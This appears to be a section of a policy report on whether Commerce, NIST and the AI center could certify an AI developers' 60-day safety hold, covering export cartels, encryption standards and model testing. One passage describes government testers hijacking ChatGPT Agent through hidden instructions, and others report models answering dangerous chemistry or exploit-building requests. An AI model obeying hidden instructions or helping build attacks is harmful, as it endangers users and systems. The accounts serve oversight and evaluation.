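The best-documented certificate belonged to Chlor/Alkali Producers International, a joint venture of the large chemical producers B.F. Goodrich, Kaiser Aluminum, Occidental and Vulcan. They applied in November 1984 to sell chlorine and caustic soda abroad together. Gibbons (1987) set out the certificate's terms in *Horizons International, Inc. and Kenchem, Inc. v. Baldrige*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia.

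The producers proposed to use a single sales agent, decide how much to export, divide foreign markets among themselves and refuse to sell to foreign competitors. The certificate let them set export prices and quantities under certain conditions. A lawyer had to attend and keep a complete record whenever members discussed prices, sales or contracts. Members could not discuss domestic prices or output, and the venture could not admit new members without an amendment to the certificate.

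Commerce's staff found that the American markets for both chemicals were highly concentrated, and that companies in the industry were under court orders from earlier antitrust cases. But the four members together had only 14 percent of the relevant American market for caustic soda and 11 percent for chlorine. The staff also calculated that a merger of the four would have raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of every company's percentage share, by 140 points for caustic soda and 93 for chlorine. They thought this too little to give the venture power over American prices, especially since its customers were large and sophisticated. They also found that the court orders did not forbid the export plan.

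The Justice Department concurred by staying silent, and Commerce issued the certificate in January 1985.

Two chemical traders, Horizons International and Kenchem, sued the following month, though they had not commented on the application while it was pending. They said the producers had a history of allocating customers, stabilizing prices, limiting output and boycotting traders like themselves. In *Horizons Intern., Inc. v. Baldridge*, the trial judge, Katz (1986), noted that nobody had asked a court to review a certificate before. He let the traders gather evidence from the other side, and they submitted affidavits and documents pointing to a price-fixing conspiracy in the industry, along with an economist's critique of the government's analysis. Katz canceled the certificate and told the departments to consider the new material.

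The appeals court reversed Katz in 1987. Gibbons held that a court should normally look only at the record Commerce had when it decided, and ask whether the decision was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Both judges recognized that the statutory deadlines had given the departments little time. Katz saw this as a reason to send the case back, but Gibbons replied that Congress had chosen the deadlines and a court could not undo them by making officials study a different record. He found the staff's reasoning careful and ordered judgment for Commerce.

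If courts deferred this much to an AI certifier, a fourth developer that objected to the 60-day agreement would have to submit its evidence during a short comment period, working from a public notice that might omit the most important details. Emails that surfaced a year later, long after the hold had ended, would not help it overturn the certificate, but it could still use them in a suit for damages. Gibbons said that in such a suit the agency's decision deserves no special deference beyond the presumption that certified conduct is lawful.

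The case also bears on how closely Justice supervises Commerce. Golden and Kolb had predicted that Justice would have a de facto veto, but Gibbons described the Attorney General's part in the decision as "de minimis". One case does not establish a pattern, and Justice was involved enough to say that it could not finish within the 30 days of an expedited review. Still, Commerce, the department that promotes exports, wrote the economic analysis in the record and the government's whole written case for allowing the venture.

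### Lawsuits and revocations since

According to Sullivan, *Horizons* was still the only reported appellate decision in 2005. He told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that other suits had been filed and none had succeeded, but he did not name any. His account ends in 2005, so it does not cover roughly half of the program's life.

Commissioner Stephen Cannon, who had helped defend the Chlor/Alkali certificate as a Justice Department official, suggested that single damages and the fee rule might explain the lack of successful cases. Sullivan said he couldn't disagree, though he gave more credit to the departments' careful review.

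A simpler explanation is that overcharging by an export venture harms buyers abroad, while the standards that a plaintiff can enforce under the 1982 Act protect American markets and American exporters. Another commissioner asked whether six of the country's ten largest corporations could use a certificate to raise prices in Bolivia or Bulgaria. Sullivan agreed that they could if there was no effect in the United States, and said that foreign antitrust law would then apply. We would therefore expect few successful American lawsuits even if certificates were sheltering effective cartels.

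Revocations are weak evidence of whether Commerce polices certificate holders' conduct. Sullivan said there had been a number of them and gave the example of a holder that fails to file its annual report. In 2007 Commerce moved to modify the Refined Sugar Trading Institute's certificate for that reason, 14 years after issuing it (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Export Trade Certificate of Review*, 2007). Sullivan also said the department sometimes received complaints about changed market conditions, but he described no case in which it had revoked a certificate because the holder's conduct had become harmful.

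### Exports and cartels

GAO concluded in 1986 that exports under the program had "not been significant". Of 40 holders that filed annual reports, 14 were still getting organized and two had gone out of business. The other 24 reported about $60 million in sales, and most of them (or their members) had been exporting before they got certificates. Many holders blamed the strong dollar. Some told the auditors that a certificate attracted business and gave them legitimacy, a benefit Congress had not really been aiming for. An AI developer might value a government certificate for the same reason and advertise it as proof that its models were safe.

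From 2001 to 2004, companies with certificates exported between $10 billion and $14 billion a year, or 1 to 2 percent of all American exports. When the commission asked how much of this was due to the program, Commerce answered that it was "virtually impossible to quantify" what the companies would have exported without it, and pointed to letters from grateful holders. The International Trade Administration is more confident on its current *Export Trading Company* page, which mentions more than $20 billion a year and lists among the advantages "Teaming up to avoid rivalries in export markets", which an antitrust lawyer might call collusion.

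The commissioners were skeptical in 2005. Debra Valentine, a former antitrust enforcer, said that if the program worked as Sullivan described, the joint ventures were legal anyway and needed no protection. Jonathan Jacobson saw no reason to protect exporters from baseless suits when every other company had to face them. Sullivan's best answer was that apple and pistachio growers can't afford the lawyers and economists who would tell them they were safe. That is a reasonable case for the program, but it does not apply to companies the size of Google.

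Sanford Litvack, another commissioner, raised the possibility that the program sheltered cartels. He read out a passage from a 1991 paper by Paul Victor, which cited studies by the Justice Department, the FTC and the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development. According to Victor, all of them had found that export cartels mainly benefit large firms and tend to encourage anticompetitive practices at home. Sullivan had never seen such a study and replied that most of the companies covered were small or medium-sized. Years earlier, James Rahl, a law professor, had warned Congress that companies dividing up foreign markets might secretly add the American one. The Chlor/Alkali conditions were clearly meant to prevent this, but nobody at the hearing had evidence on whether such conditions work.

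The Antitrust Modernization Commission concluded in 2007 , and told the president, that special treatment for particular industries, including exemptions, is unnecessary. Four of its 12 members went further and called for repeal of the 1982 Act and three other exemptions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Scrap McCarran, Commission Urges* (2007). Congress kept the Act.

By then the exemption's defenders included a coalition of its users, the Joint Export Trade Alliance, which wrote the letter *Immunities and Exemptions* (2005), and Commerce, which strongly supported the program. The academics and economists Darren Bush, Gregory Leonard and Stephen Ross had drawn up a framework for the commission under which Congress would weigh the costs and benefits of each exemption and reconsider it periodically. Commerce replied that the framework should not apply to export certificates, because they could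 not injure American consumers, and that exporters needed long-term certainty. An agency that runs an exemption will usually want to keep it, as will the companies that benefit from it, so if Congress wants an AI exemption to expire, it should probably write the date into the original law.

### Why Commerce refuses so few applications

Sullivan told the commission that Commerce denies few certificates, that applicants usually withdraw rather than be denied, and that many certificates differ from what the applicant requested. He presented this as a sign of careful screening, which it probably is in part. By early 1986 the export office had counseled more than 400 firms about antitrust and other exporting matters, many times the number of certificates it had issued. Staff who help with an application have many chances to tell the applicant that a plan won't pass.

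But Mendelowitz reported that many early applicants withdrew because they had no antitrust problem. Their products did not compete with each other's, or they did not want to fix prices. Two of the 62 certificates Commerce issued raised no antitrust issue either. We could learn almost nothing about the reviewers from a low refusal rate among applications like these.

Approval may also be too easy. The office is tiny, it exists to promote exports, and in the one case that produced a detailed public record, the Justice Department concurred by saying nothing. However, the staff in that case wrote down their reasons and imposed nearly every kind of restriction that the guidelines mention.

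The harmlessness of most applications probably explains more than either of the other two factors, since the law screens out anything with a substantial domestic effect before the staff have to exercise much judgment. Finding out how much the staff add would require comparing original applications with final certificates and reading the files on withdrawn applications. The 1982 Act keeps most of that material confidential, and the U.S. Department of Commerce does the same with its counseling sessions. An AI law could require the certifier to publish how many applications it received, how many the applicants withdrew, and what it made them change. This would reveal few business secrets and let Congress tell a strict certifier from a lenient one.

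### A few powerful firms at home

The commission's chair, Deborah Garza, asked what would happen if nearly all of the big American oil or chemical companies applied for a certificate together. Sullivan expected both departments to be "exceptionally skeptical", particularly if the domestic market was concentrated. He also said that certificates contain a standard term forbidding holders to restrict output. This seems slightly inconsistent with letting Chlor/Alkali set export quantities, but he seems to have meant that members must remain free to produce and export outside the joint venture. A coordinated delay would work only if the developers gave up that freedom.

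If each of the three developers in the 60-day agreement had a quarter of the market, treating them as one company would raise the concentration index by 3,750 points, about 27 times the increase that Commerce's staff accepted for caustic soda. Their customers would include millions of ordinary subscribers, who are in a much weaker position than an industrial buyer of chlorine.

Nobody knows how Commerce would handle an application for a domestic pact that several of the country's most powerful companies wanted, because the 1982 Act has never allowed it to approve one. The department has never had to refuse such a pact, or revoke approval of one while the companies were still relying on it.

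## How NIST has made technical standards, and where it was compromised

A certifier would have to judge whether the test behind a safety agreement measures a real danger. Commerce's export staff have never had to make that judgment under the 1982 Act, but NIST, in the same department, specializes in measurement. Its record in encryption is the most useful to examine, because evaluating encryption also means judging whether a product can withstand a clever adversary.

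### An agency with little power to compel

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. It runs laboratories, brings experts together, and publishes methods and standards. It does not license products or fine companies, and private firms can ignore most of what it publishes. The Secretary of Commerce can make its computer security standards binding on the unclassified systems of federal agencies. But Smid (2021) recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that for many years agencies could waive NIST's standards, and that several were slow to adopt its first encryption standard.

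A voluntary standard can still have a lot of influence. Smid notes that a business using government-approved encryption can argue that it took proper care of its data. Legislators also use NIST's work. A 2025 Texas law, for example, made substantial compliance with NIST's guidance on generative AI part of a defense against state enforcement.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from private "voluntary consensus bodies", in which companies and other interested parties write the rules together, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government standard instead has to explain why. NIST coordinates this policy. If a private body had already written a safety test for AI models, a certifier in Commerce would have a legal reason to start with that test. Many of the people best qualified to write such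 a test work for the companies that would be applying for exemptions. The certifier could reject the test as impractical, but it would need its own experts to defend that decision and find something better.

### The AES contest

NIST's first encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, used a 56-bit key, which critics thought was too short from the beginning. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours by trying possible keys one after another.

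The government had already proposed a different system, the Clipper chip, in 1993. The chip contained a secret cipher called SKIPJACK and a scheme that let officials with a court order recover the key. Five invited experts examined the cipher and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but their finding changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a security flaw in the key-recovery scheme. Smid wonders whether a larger group of reviewers would have caught it earlier. American manufacturers also expected foreign customers to refuse the product, which put NIST in an awkward position because its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American business.

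In January 1997 NIST announced an open contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which would replace DES. It first asked the public to comment on the criteria. At a workshop that April, participants agreed on key sizes, the issue that had caused distrust for 20 years. NIST formally called for entries in September. Entrants had to supply source code and their own analysis of known attacks, and the winner had to be free for anyone in the world to use. Security was the most important criterion, ahead of cost and flexibility, according to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001).

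NIST received 21 entries and accepted 15. Cryptographers then tried to break them, and by the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, they had claimed attacks on five, including Deutsche Telekom's entry. NIST named five finalists that August and posted online the 136 sets of comments it received on them. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, a cipher by two Belgians, over finalists from IBM and RSA Laboratories. It published the standard in November 2001. By 2020 more than 5,700 implementations had passed validation, and nobody had published a practical attack on the full cipher.

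NIST had no money to pay outside researchers and worried that it had too few staff to analyze every contest entry. But the contest made good use of outsiders' self-interest, because academics wanted to publish attacks and entrants had a reason to find faults in each other's work. NIST still made the decision itself. Nechvatal and colleagues explain that the selection team considered scoring each cipher numerically but concluded that any weighting would be debatable, so it made an overall judgment and published its reasons.

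The National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, was advising NIST. If the NSA had reported a classified weakness in one of the entries, NIST might have had to reject a cipher without telling anyone why. Smid says that the two agencies discussed this and found no good answer, and that fortunately the situation never arose. It might well arise with AI. If an intelligence agency had secret evidence that a model was dangerous, a fourth developer that objected to the 60-day agreement could not respond to that evidence.

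A contest for AI safety tests would also be harder to run. The AES contest took almost five years, and at the rate METR measured, the length of task AI can complete would double about 14 times in that period. A good cipher stays secure when everybody knows how it works, because only the key is secret, but developers who have seen the questions in a safety test can train their models to pass it. NIST could hold a public contest to choose the testing method, but it would have to keep the questions secret.

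### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST developed its standard for random numbers very differently. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict them can defeat most of the encryption that depends on them. In 1998 NIST began working on new random number generators with X9, a standards committee for the financial industry. In 2003 an NSA design called Dual_EC_DRBG was added to the committee's draft.

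The generator relies on two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number that changes at every step. Call the current secret s. The generator computes the point sQ and releases most of the digits of one of its coordinates as output. It then computes sP to get its next secret. Now suppose that whoever chose the points secretly knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output, trying some 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and multiply it by d:

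d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The result gives the generator's next secret, which is enough to compute all later output. This hidden access is called a trapdoor. The NSA supplied P and Q.

Members of X9, including NIST, learned of the possible trapdoor in 2005. In early 2006, two independent studies showed that the generator's output was not random enough, according to a 2014 post by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein on the cr.yp.to blog. Discarding more digits would have fixed this and made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said that no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

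NIST published the standard in 2006 with the NSA's points as the default. It added instructions for generating other points, but products seeking NIST validation had to include the originals. When the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the possible trapdoor in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. More than 50 validated products came to include the algorithm. Most offered other generators too, but RSA's widely used BSAFE library made this one the default, according to Threatpost.

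In September 2013 news organizations reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. NIST had first learned of the problem eight years earlier. NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft the following April, citing both its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final revision followed in June 2015, according to *NIST revises key computer security publication on random number generation* (2015).

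### The outside review and the reforms

NIST asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate how the agency made encryption standards. The committee recruited seven outside experts, including Vint Cerf of Google, the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. Their individual reports appear in the committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

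Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a trapdoor, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there wasn't one. His main criticism was that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment". It had no elliptic curve experts on staff at the time, and its employees were short of time, so they concentrated on the generators they understood. They also adopted too much from X9. Felten observed that private standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that seems harmless and has one determined backer.

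NIST staff told the experts that they had asked whether the algorithm was likely to have a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to recommend an algorithm that could have one. A certifier could easily make the same mistake with the 60-day agreement. It might ask whether the three developers are secretly running a cartel, find no evidence, and approve the agreement. It would do better to ask whether the agreement could work as a cartel, and whether a different design would prevent that.

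The experts had only about two months for their review, nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting, and the NSA had not finished clearing its correspondence with NIST for release. They praised NIST's openness, and Cerf thought its staff were probably too hard on themselves. The NSA had also given NIST good advice, suggesting changes to DES that protected the cipher against a form of attack outside researchers had not yet discovered. NIST needed the NSA's knowledge, but it also needed enough of its own to judge the NSA's advice.

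The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more experts, document its decisions, use open competitions where appropriate and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. It also suggested that NIST seek changes to its legal duty to consult the NSA if that duty got in the way. NIST told the experts that it would now acknowledge all NSA contributions to a standard. According to NIST (2014), the agency also began an internal review of its existing encryption guidance. NIST says it finalized a written process in March 2016 that incorporated the committee's recommendations.

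These reforms depend on having enough qualified people. According to CyberScoop, a NIST official said the agency had made progress on its queue of encryption products awaiting testing "in spite of" recent staff losses, and that the queue would be in much better shape if those staff had stayed.

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair is probably the most important warning in NIST's record for anyone designing an AI certifier. NIST deferred to the NSA mainly because the NSA knew far more about the subject. With a safety agreement, the applicants would usually know the most about their own models and would have their own commercial aims. If the certifier could not check their claims, it might defer to them too.

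### Lattice cryptography in December 2026

In late 2026, an internal Anthropic model found a way for a future quantum computer to attack problems related to two of NIST's newest encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which both rely on mathematical structures called lattices. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, after two weeks of rumors that included false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older and widely used system (Martin 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

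A group of outside cryptographers, some of whom had received the results on 16 November, published its own view the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack needs far more computation against the actual standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The discovery matters because it means scaling up these systems would add less security than people had thought. The group expected the attack to improve and urged NIST to standardize more varied designs.

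On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It told organizations to speed up their move to the new systems and said that it and other cryptographers should re-evaluate their projections. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that five weeks earlier NIST had published a timetable that would disallow the older, quantum-vulnerable methods after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031.

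A three-day response is fast enough to be useful even during a 60-day hold. NIST was also more candid than in its 2007 reply to Schneier, since it admitted that existing projections might be wrong. It had already begun to diversify. In 2024 it published a signature standard that does not use lattices, and in 2025 it chose a non-lattice backup for ML-KEM.

However, NIST was judging its own standards, so it had an obvious reason to stay confident in them. Its verdict is credible largely because independent experts had reached a similar one and explained why, using public papers. A certifier examining an unreleased AI model would usually lack that kind of public check.

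### From encryption to AI

NIST's best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress requested in a law passed at the start of 2021. NIST published the framework in January 2023 after receiving about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. It is voluntary, and it sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern:** give people responsibility for AI risks and set policies for handling them.
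- **Map:** work out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

The framework offers some support for a coordinated delay. It advises that where a system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage those risks. But by design it does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so a company can follow all of it and still choose its own threshold. For the 60-day agreement, the certifier would need to know what cyber score justifies a hold, which the framework does not specify.

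The framework is also open to political direction. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These topics have little to do with cyber capability, but a certifier would rely on guidance that the White House can ask NIST to rewrite.

A newer program comes closer to the testing that a certifier would need. On 27 July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) explains that NIST keeps the data hidden so that developers cannot train on it. The first phase has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. This phase will accept only a few additional tests and models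 while NIST works out its procedures with outside partners.

NIST has done this kind of work before. In 2019 it published results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and reported that many produced far more false matches for some racial groups than for others. The results were unwelcome to much of the industry, so they are decent evidence that NIST will publish measurements companies dislike.

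Still, the new program measures how well models perform, and its stated purpose is to speed up innovation. The AI center does the kind of testing needed to find out whether a model can break into a power company's network. This is different from measuring performance because the tester has to get the model to do the most harm it can, and the model might fail to break in only because the tester did not try hard enough.

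### Standards that shut out rivals

Even an accurate safety test can harm competition, for example if it suits the three developers' models better than a fourth's. Two Supreme Court cases show how companies have used safety standards against their rivals.

The first, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. The society, a private body, wrote a boiler code that most states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades, until a small company called Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay and won over an important customer.

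A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the society's relevant subcommittee. He and his colleagues met with the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society whether its code allowed a time delay. The chairman then drafted the society's reply, which misleadingly implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to prevent such abuses.

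*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned plastic conduit, a tube that protects electrical wiring. A private association was revising its model electrical code, which state and local governments routinely adopted, and an expert panel had approved plastic conduit. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The campaign broke none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to treat it as a form of political lobbying, which is generally exempt from antitrust law.

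These precedents give private standards bodies good reason to be careful. Congress reduced the risk in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which gave standards bodies access to the notification scheme for joint research ventures and its limit on damages. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal.

But the 2004 law protects only the organization that develops a standard, and its participants remain under the ordinary antitrust rules. If OpenAI and Google helped a qualifying body write a cyber test, they would get no special protection for that work or for a separate agreement to hold back any model that failed. The law also excludes work that involves exchanging price information or dividing up markets.

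If NIST wrote the test instead, a fourth developer could not sue it under antitrust law, because the Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government. A suit against rivals who had openly lobbied NIST for a test that suited their own models would probably also fail, since courts generally protect attempts to persuade government. Giving the job to NIST would therefore remove some of the legal deterrents that those two cases created. A new law should replace them with public drafts, disclosure of who proposed each part of the test, and a right to challenge the result.

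### NIST's share of the certifier's job

NIST's record mainly supports its ability to judge the safety claim, the first of the three abilities a certifier needs. The agency can organize experts, run tests on hidden data and admit mistakes, though it sometimes takes years to do so. It would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to disagree with the companies that build them, and outsiders with permission to attack its tests.

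NIST's record has almost no evidence that it can judge harm to competition. In the AES contest it considered patents and licensing costs because it wanted a standard that everyone could use, but it did not have to estimate what consumers would lose if rivals delayed a product. Its scientists might tell the certifier that a 60-day hold gives defenders enough time to fix their software, but they would have no particular insight into whether a 40-day hold would harm the market less.

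The evidence on NIST's impartiality is mixed. NIST treated private competitors fairly when it chose a Belgian cipher over IBM's under rules it had published in advance. It was much less independent when another part of the government pressured it in private on a subject where it lacked expertise. An AI certifier could face all of those conditions at once, so Congress should not rely on NIST's reputation for neutrality to protect a fourth developer or the public.

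## What the AI center's testing agreements with developers show

Since 2024 the AI center has tested American developers' models under voluntary agreements, often before the models went on sale. This testing is the closest any part of the Commerce Department has come to doing a certifier's technical work.

### Five developers and no published text

The center signed its first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding gave the center access to major new models before and after their release. The center and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The center planned to work with its UK counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute, to suggest safety improvements.

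In May 2026 the center added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they cover testing before and after release, as the 2024 agreements did, and also testing in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. NIST also said the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

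The fullest public description of the testing agreements' terms is a slide that NIST (2026) showed the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology in March 2026. It lists "privileged access" to models, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the companies' terms of service, which would otherwise forbid the center's staff from attacking the models.

| Term | Anthropic and OpenAI (2024, since updated) | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) |
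|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models | Frontier models, often with weaker safeguards or none |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Classified testing | Not in the 2024 announcement; the updated versions may allow it | Allowed |
| Confidentiality | The center shares results confidentially | Probably the same |
| Right to withdraw | Participation is voluntary; exact terms unknown | Participation is voluntary; exact terms unknown |

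Neither Commerce nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements, including the updated ones. In May 2026 the department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three newest agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long before a release the center gets a model, whether a developer can stop a test that is going badly, or how much notice a developer must give before ending its agreement.

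The confidentiality term could cause problems for a certifier. NIST's slide lists two purposes for sharing results: improving safeguards and developing better tests. If the three developers in the 60-day agreement applied for an exemption, the center might already have test results that undermined their case. It is unclear whether the center could use those results against them, or show them to a fourth developer objecting to the exemption.

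### What the tests have found

According to NIST, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. The public can read only some of this work, and the center has since stopped publishing its findings. The total shows that developers keep handing over their models, but it doesn't show much about how good the tests are.

Some of the best evidence of the quality of the center's testing comes from OpenAI. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the center's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. The staff found two new vulnerabilities, which at first looked useless because of OpenAI's other defenses. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads while it works. The combined attack succeeded about half the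 time. It would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI's account is fairly good evidence of the team's skill, even though the company chose to publish it and the story ends well. Companies don't usually like to advertise that a government team broke into their product. In a later, less favorable comparison, Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the center.

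### An American model: o1

In December 2024 the center and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The center tested the model's cyber skills on 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The model worked as an agent, running commands and reading the results, and had ten attempts at each puzzle with up to 100 messages per attempt.

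o1 solved 45 percent of the puzzles at least once (18 puzzles), against 35 percent (14 puzzles) for the best older model. By the formula in US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the standard error on each score is about eight percentage points, so the gap could partly reflect the choice of puzzles. However, o1 solved every puzzle that any of the older models solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them had solved. Specialists from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency also read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. In biology and AI development, o1 did about as well as the older models.

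The testers acknowledged that they had limited time and received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools. They also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They warned readers not to treat the results as evidence of whether any system "is safe or appropriate for release".

If the center became a certifier, the timing of its published findings would have to change. The testers gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release, but the public got them on 18 December, 13 days after the model came out. NIST's summary of the exercise, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1 a score of 36 percent on the British institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, while the full technical report gives 46 percent. The two figures may come from different ways of counting attempts,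 but a developer whose product depended on the score would want to know whether they do.

### A Chinese model: DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, was bolder. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the center could run it on its own cloud servers without anyone's permission. The center used nine benchmarks, or standardized tests, in five fields, and committed to the overall set in advance so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

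To combine the results, the center borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The center finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With this 460-point gap, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

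CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. But the center also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

The o1 report warned that its comparisons between models were not reliable, while the main finding about DeepSeek V4 was a comparison. Some of the difference is reasonable, since the center's methods had improved and a model with public weights is easier to study without time pressure. But politics has also affected the framing. When the center evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI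 dominates".

The staff's own writing is usually more careful than that. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes another Chinese model's security as mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests and seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese models with public weights, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. A certifier would need to make balanced findings like this. It is less clear whether the center would be as frank in public about an American company that could respond by ending its testing agreement.

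### The 30-day review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It gave tasks to the Treasury secretary and the director of the NSA, among others, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). Officials had to design a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced American models could carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that they finished it by the early August deadline.

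The administration then decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies attended a White House meeting about the framework and agreed to it, but the public knows its contents only from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms:

- A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The model should be as close to launch as possible.
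- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. Neither condition has a clear definition.
- Officials from several agencies run the review. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models count, and the benchmarking process can be secret.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's own employees reportedly have limited access to it.

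Smaller developers and those that release their weights complained that officials had left them out. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and it appears not to cover models with public weights. Some people thought the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

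A fourth developer could make the same complaint about a certified test in the 60-day agreement. Under the August framework, an excluded developer cannot even read the criteria.

The total wait would also depend on when the 60-day hold began. If it began when the government received the model, the agreement would add only 30 days to a full-length review. If it began after such a review, customers would wait 90 days in total. An application for an exemption would have to specify when the hold starts.

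The most interesting part of the framework for safety is the limit on employees' access. The 60-day agreement keeps a model off the market, but its developer could still use it internally, for example to write code or help build the next model. A developer that did so could end the hold further ahead of its smaller rivals than it was before.

### Scale AI and other partners

The center builds some of its tests with outside help. In February 2025 it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that develops tests and other evaluation tools for governments and businesses. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026 and consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or harmful purposes.

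Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered questions even when they recognized that the questions might be dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

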